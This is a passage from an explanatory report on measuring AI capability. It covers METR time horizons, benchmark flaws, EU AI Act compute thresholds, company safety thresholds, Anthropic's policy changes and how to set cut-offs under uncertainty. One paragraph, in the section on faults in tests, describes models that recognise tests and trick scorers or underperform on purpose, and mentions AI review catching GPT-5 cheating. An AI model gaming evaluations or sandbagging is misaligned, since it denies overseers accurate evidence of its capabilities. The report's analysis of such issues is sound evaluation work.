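Tests that a machine can score tend to have clear-cut tasks, and until recently forecasters had little else to use, so Naam does not accuse METR of carelessness. Naam also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted, but the 50% horizons calculated above weaken that point.

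One of three objections Naam responds to in an addendum is that ECI may not be the best measure to start from. A conversion error alone is unlikely to explain the gap. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, and each doubling corresponded to between 4.1 and 5.4 index points in the earlier comparisons, so the index would have to be wrong by more than 20 points, nearly the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The choice of curve does not help explain the gap either, because METR found that reasonable alternatives to its own curve could double the 80% horizons of recent models, which would widen the gap.

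The second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. That could affect the comparison with the best horizon on 1 September, but not the matched comparison, because that is made only between models from the same company.

Impossible tasks are a more serious problem. Researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could deliver, such as a fix for a fault on a machine that the agent cannot reach, or a speed-up that the hardware does not allow. METR checks its tasks and can repair or remove broken ones. If a fixed share of real requests is impossible,

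success rate = (1 − impossible share) × success rate on possible tasks

If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. The table shows how much impossible requests shorten a measured horizon, using the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example.

| Impossible share | 50% horizon is too short by a factor of | 80% horizon is too short by a factor of |
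|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 15% | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| 19% | 1.7 | 32 |
| 20% | 1.8 | no 80% horizon exists |

If 19% of real requests were impossible, that would produce almost all of Naam's factor of 33 even with no difference in capability. The true share is unknown. It must be below 20% for the shortest tasks, since agents complete 80% of those, but it could be higher for longer ones. An 80% horizon is therefore a poor way to compare real requests with tasks that METR has checked.

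At 50% success the gap is smaller but still large. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about 40 hours is 18 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's October figures. Much of this gap could come from how familiar the human workers are with the project. METR's human times are for people new to a project, and in a small METR experiment on its own code, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know their projects well, even a fivefold difference, combined with an impossible share of 15%, would reduce the gap from 18 times to about 2.4 times.

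Naam is right that a 40-hour horizon does not mean a researcher can hand over a week of their own work, and METR agrees. But the internal data do not show that METR's chart is wrong about the tasks it covers, nor do they show how much of the remaining gap comes from messiness.

### Faults in the tests

Some benchmarks are poor guides even to the field they are meant to cover. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on benchmarks and found that only about half offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. About a quarter used convenience samples, which means the designers chose tasks that were easy to get rather than tasks that represented the field.

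They give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problem writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on it and still make mistakes with the large, awkward numbers of an engineering problem.

Many tests also lack a useful human comparison. METR (2026) notes that most benchmarks for AI research report no human result, or only what people achieved in 8 or 40 hours. The problems also often differ from work at leading companies. An agent might solve textbook problems well but be unable to improve methods that experts have already heavily optimised.

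Contamination occurs when a model has seen the test questions, or close copies of them, in training. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Removing them makes little difference for most models, but it lowers the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 40%, from 12 hours to about seven. METR traces the drop to high scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Those scores could reflect exposure in training or real skill at that kind of problem.

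Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability, is another source of error. In a field that few people have tested, testers may not have adjusted the tools for each model the way METR does, and a capable model can score badly because its tools are poor. The effect can be large, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. People who compare fields should therefore report how much effort went into the tools for each field.

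Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently than it would in real use. It might try to trick the scorer, work more carefully than usual or deliberately do badly. These behaviours would push the score in different directions, so testers cannot apply a standard correction, but they can look for signs of them in the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning that caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

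### Validating a measure in a new field

An insurer could find out in five steps whether time horizons are a useful guide to how well AI can handle household claims.

1. Define the quality before looking at any results. For example, the insurer might want to measure how often an agent, without help, reaches a decision that an experienced claims handler would defend on appeal. It should also specify what it is not measuring, such as how politely the agent writes to customers.

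2. Sample tasks from the real work. The insurer could draw 300 claims at random from the past year, including those with missing documents. If it chose only claims that a program could score, it would be testing the tidy part of the job.

3. Obtain human baselines. New recruits and experienced staff should both attempt the claims, because their times may differ several-fold. The insurer should record failures as well as times. If nobody can settle 30 of the 300 claims, no agent can be expected to score above 90%.

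4. Predict results that played no part in building the measure. The insurer could fit a curve to 200 claims and predict the other 100, then try claims from another region, since ADeLe's predictions were less accurate on unfamiliar benchmarks. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially for new collections of tasks. Such plots would reveal a range of lengths over which claims barely get harder.

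5. Compare the predictions with outcomes in use. The insurer should assign new claims to agents or staff at random, because staff who choose what to delegate may keep the hardest claims for themselves. It should then count the time people spend checking and correcting the agents' work, and follow the claims long enough to see which decisions customers successfully appeal.

The fourth step needs a simple baseline. Suppose an agent settles 90% of short claims and 30% of long ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Predicting the average, 60%, for every claim gives a mean squared error of 0.24 (counting success as 1 and failure as 0). Predicting 90% for short claims and 30% for long ones reduces the error to 0.15. If using length doesn't reduce the error, a time horizon is the wrong measure for these claims, however well it works for software.

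The last step converts a success rate into human time saved. Suppose a claim takes a person three hours, checking the agent's decision takes half an hour, and a person has to redo every failed claim from the start. At a 60% success rate, each claim takes 0.5 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.7 hours of human time, a saving of 43%. At 10% it takes 3.2 hours, which is longer than without the agent. The agent saves time only if it succeeds more than about 17% of the time, and faster checking would lower that threshold.

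## When is a threshold still needed, and how is one set on a continuous scale?

The insurer's agent saves time only if its success rate is above 17%. This threshold does not depend on how well the agent performs. If checking a decision took an hour instead of half an hour, the threshold would rise to 33% for the same agent.

The insurer can measure the agent's success rate to a tenth of a percentage point, but it still has to decide whether to hand over the claims. Similarly, a company has to decide whether to release a model, and a law either applies to a model or doesn't. A continuous measure provides evidence for these yes-or-no decisions, but whoever makes them has to set the cut-off, based on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

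It helps to separate disagreements about a model's score from disagreements about where the cut-off should be. If two people agree that a model scores 147 but disagree about whether danger starts at 145 or 150, retesting the model won't settle their disagreement. Retesting might settle it if they agree on 150 but disagree about the score.

A cut-off also requires less of a scale than a claim about speed does, because the scale only has to rank the models correctly. Stretching one part of the scale and moving the cut-off with it leaves the same models above the cut-off.

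### Training compute in the EU AI Act

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" have extra duties to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

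Training compute is convenient for a law to use because it has a true zero, a developer can estimate it before training starts, and it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test questions. But it doesn't measure what a model can do. Ho and colleagues estimated, very roughly, that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would take about 5 × 10²² in 2026, some 200 times below a threshold of 10²⁵. Training compute also leaves out the computing power a reasoning model uses while it answers.

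Under the EU AI Act, a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk even though it is above the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also change the threshold.

### European proposals for graded measures

In October 2025 the European Commission (2025) announced six outside studies, prepared for its Joint Research Centre, on how to assess general-purpose models. The studies do not represent the Commission's position, but several include proposals to replace or supplement compute with measures like those in earlier sections.

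Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, deal with whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. They propose using ADeLe to score it in four domains:

- attention and scanning
- comprehension and expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

They then combine the four scores into one measure of generality and recommend how to choose a threshold on it. A regulator who adopts this approach chooses both how to combine the scores and where to set the threshold. Suppose a model scores 4 in three domains and 1 in the fourth, and the threshold is 3. The model counts as general-purpose if the regulator averages the scores (3.25), but not if the regulator uses the lowest score (1).

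*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) applies principal component analysis to a varied set of benchmarks, much as Ruan and colleagues did, to get a capability measure for the systemic-risk test. Because the Act compares models with the most advanced ones, a cut-off on such a measure would presumably have to rise over time. If it were always 10 points below the best score on the Epoch index, it would have been 140 when GPT-5 came out and would be 164 now. GPT-5, which scores 150, would have lost its extra duties without becoming any safer. A rising cut-off makes sense if the danger comes from abilities that society hasn't yet prepared for, but not if a fixed level of ability is dangerous in itself.

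Another of the studies proposes measuring reach, which is unrelated to capability. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes reach as the number of people who use a model. A fault in a mediocre model with 500 million users could do more damage than the same fault in a better model with 5,000.

### Capability thresholds at AI companies

AI companies mostly define their thresholds by what a model would make possible in the world. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company reduced its levels to two. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open up new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for High capability before the company deploys a model, and for Critical capability during development as well.

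Google DeepMind's framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. The table shows what the main company thresholds are based on.

| Company | Threshold | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | known types of chemical and biological weapon | significant help to people with basic technical training |
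| Anthropic | new types of such weapons | ability to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists |
| Anthropic | high-stakes sabotage by AI | how far people rely on a system, what it can access, and its capacity for autonomy and subterfuge |
| Anthropic | automated research | replacing all research staff, or doubling the pace of AI progress |
| OpenAI | High, Critical | existing or new routes to severe harm |
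| Google DeepMind | critical capability levels | heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards |

None of these is a score, so evaluators have to infer from test results whether a model has reached them. Google DeepMind uses "alert thresholds", test results that a model should reach before it reaches the critical level. In 2025, its Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but the company judged that it had not reached the critical level.

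Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the closest to a numerical one. It is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, defined in the policy as within a factor of five. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the earlier rate, and automated research is plausibly the main cause.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally grow threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling that rate gives an 81-fold gain, not an 18-fold one, so the example measures progress on a logarithmic scale. Unlike a simple cut-off on a score, a threshold on the rate of progress depends on how the scale is spaced, because it compares the sizes of gains.

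Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July. The July version covers the case in which AI speeds up research while other factors slow it down. Suppose progress would have fallen from 15 points a year to 7 without AI, but AI kept it at 15. AI has then roughly doubled the pace, but the threshold is not met because the policy also requires twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed significantly. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

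### Anthropic's statement of 10 November 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in such estimates. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed it.

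Anthropic's position then changed within about two weeks, mostly in filings for its stock-market listing:

| Date | What Anthropic stated |
|---|---|
| 26 October | it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | this had already happened in the past, and it might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, had not met the threshold, though this was uncertain |
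| 10 November | it had met the threshold |

The last statement appeared in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company wrote that it had relied on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The statements of 9 and 10 November are compatible because the first is about one model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

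A good reason to let expectations count is that benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. If a doubled pace takes six months to show up in the scores, a company that waits for them will have made a year's worth of progress at the old rate before it acts. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner points out that the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. Anthropic also kept METR from publishing forecasts of how future models would score.

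Anthropic's policy allowed it to keep developing AI after the threshold was met. The policy requires ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work (which AI checks for threats), systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports that outsiders review. Anthropic commits to delaying development only in certain situations. For example, it would delay if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model and could not yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained.

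### Setting a cut-off under uncertainty

Suppose any model with a true capability of 150 or more needs a safeguard. A test scores a model at 147, with a standard error of 3. If the error follows a bell curve and all values were equally plausible before the test, there is a 16% chance that the model's true capability is at least 150.

Whether 16% is enough to act on depends on the costs. A miss means leaving out a safeguard that was necessary, and a false alarm means adding one that wasn't. Suppose a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. If p is the chance that the model is at or above 150, leaving out the safeguard has an expected cost of 9 × p, and adding it has an expected cost of 1 × (1 − p). Adding it is cheaper when p is more than 10%. In general,

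probability at which to act = 1 / (1 + cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm)

An estimate of 146.2 leaves a 10% chance that the true value is at least 150, so the developer should apply the safeguard at estimates of about 146 or higher. The model estimated at 147 gets the safeguard, although its true value is probably below the threshold. The table shows how the cut-off changes with the costs and the precision of the test.

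| A miss costs | Act when the chance exceeds | Standard error 1 | Standard error 3 | Standard error 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same as a false alarm | 50% | 150.0 | 150.0 | 150.0 |
| 3 times as much | 25% | 149.3 | 148.0 | 146.0 |
| 9 times as much | 10% | 148.7 | 146.2 | 142.3 |
| 99 times as much | 1% | 147.7 | 143.0 | 136.0 |

Under this rule, a developer with a precise test can wait longer before acting, which gives it a reason to test well. But if a regulator has to prove with 95% confidence that a model is above the threshold, the developer benefits from an imprecise test. The regulator could act only once the estimate reached 154.9 with a standard error of 3, or 159.9 with a standard error of 6. In 2024, Anthropic's policy began to require the opposite, a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold.

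The standard error doesn't cover every source of error. Testers may have failed to draw out the model's full ability. If better tools would add 2 points, the model's score should be 149 rather than 147, and the chance that it is at or above 150 rises from 16% to 37%. The threshold may also be uncertain, because nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. If the threshold of 150 has a standard error of 4, independent of the error in the test, the combined standard error is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the developer should act once the score reaches 143.6.

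Models also improve between tests. The best score on the Epoch index has been rising by about 14 points a year, or 7 points in six months. To allow for this, a developer that tests every six months would have to act at a score of about 139 instead of 146, while one that tests every three months could wait until about 143. Anthropic moved from a three-month interval to a six-month one in 2024, explaining that the shorter interval favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. In this example, thorough tests that cut the standard error from 3 to 1 would raise the cut-off by 2.6 points, less than the 3.5 points by which the longer interval would lower it.

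Anthropic's first policy had a safety margin of this kind, a sixfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better training methods). The company dropped the figure in 2024 because it could not predict with confidence how large the margin should be. That is a fair objection to the sixfold figure, but a policy without a number still has a margin, and it is harder for outsiders to tell how large it is.

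Companies rarely publish the probability at which they would act. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. "Cannot rule out" could mean a 2% chance or a 40% chance. If the threshold were 150 and the standard error 3, these probabilities would correspond to capability estimates of about 144 and 149.

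### Fixed lines or graded duties?

A fixed threshold is clear enough that developers can plan for it and a court can decide whether someone crossed it, but it rewards developers for staying just below it. Suppose a model that scores 150 or more needs an audit costing $2 million. The developer of a model at 150.5 can save the whole sum by lowering the model's score by slightly more than half a point. If required audit spending instead rose by $100,000 for each point above 130, the same reduction would save only about $50,000.

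A developer may not even have to change the model to get a score below the cut-off. If it can run ten independent tests, each with a standard error of 3, and report only the lowest result, a model whose true score is exactly 150 will have a reported score of about 145 on average. That is below the seemingly strict cut-off of 146 from the earlier example. A regulator can prevent this by requiring the developer to report every result, or by choosing the test.

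Graded duties avoid the sudden jump at a threshold, but they need a better scale. Charging $100,000 a point makes sense only if each point adds a similar amount of risk, and nobody has shown that for any capability index. Graded duties also leave more room for judgement. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* now asks for strong arguments that a model is safe instead of listing fixed controls for future models, and it concedes that developers' ideas of good risk assessment may differ greatly. A developer can keep asking for more studies before it accepts a stricter duty.

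Anthropic's experience suggests that whether a fixed line is hard to move under pressure, as its defenders often argue, depends on who can move it. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the fixed trigger in the company's earlier policy. If AI reached a certain threshold, Anthropic would stop training unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy and dropped the pledge to pause.

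The timing doesn't show that the approaching threshold caused the change. Anthropic's stated reason was that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That could be true, but the company could have foreseen it when it made the pledge. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Anthropic could not have rewritten a legal threshold alone, and such a threshold could also have bound its competitors.

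The new policy keeps some fixed duties. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic still commits to at least its current level of protection against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic also has to publish a risk report every three to six months. If it determines that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed, it has to publish an analysis within 30 days. Deadlines like these are much easier to enforce than a capability threshold because days are easy to count, although Anthropic itself decides when the 30 days begin.

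A regulator could combine the two approaches by fixing the score that triggers a review and basing the safeguards on the evidence. For example, a score of 146 could trigger an outside review with a 30-day limit, and the reviewers could then choose safeguards to suit the model. The strictest safeguards would apply until the review was finished, to remove the incentive to delay it.
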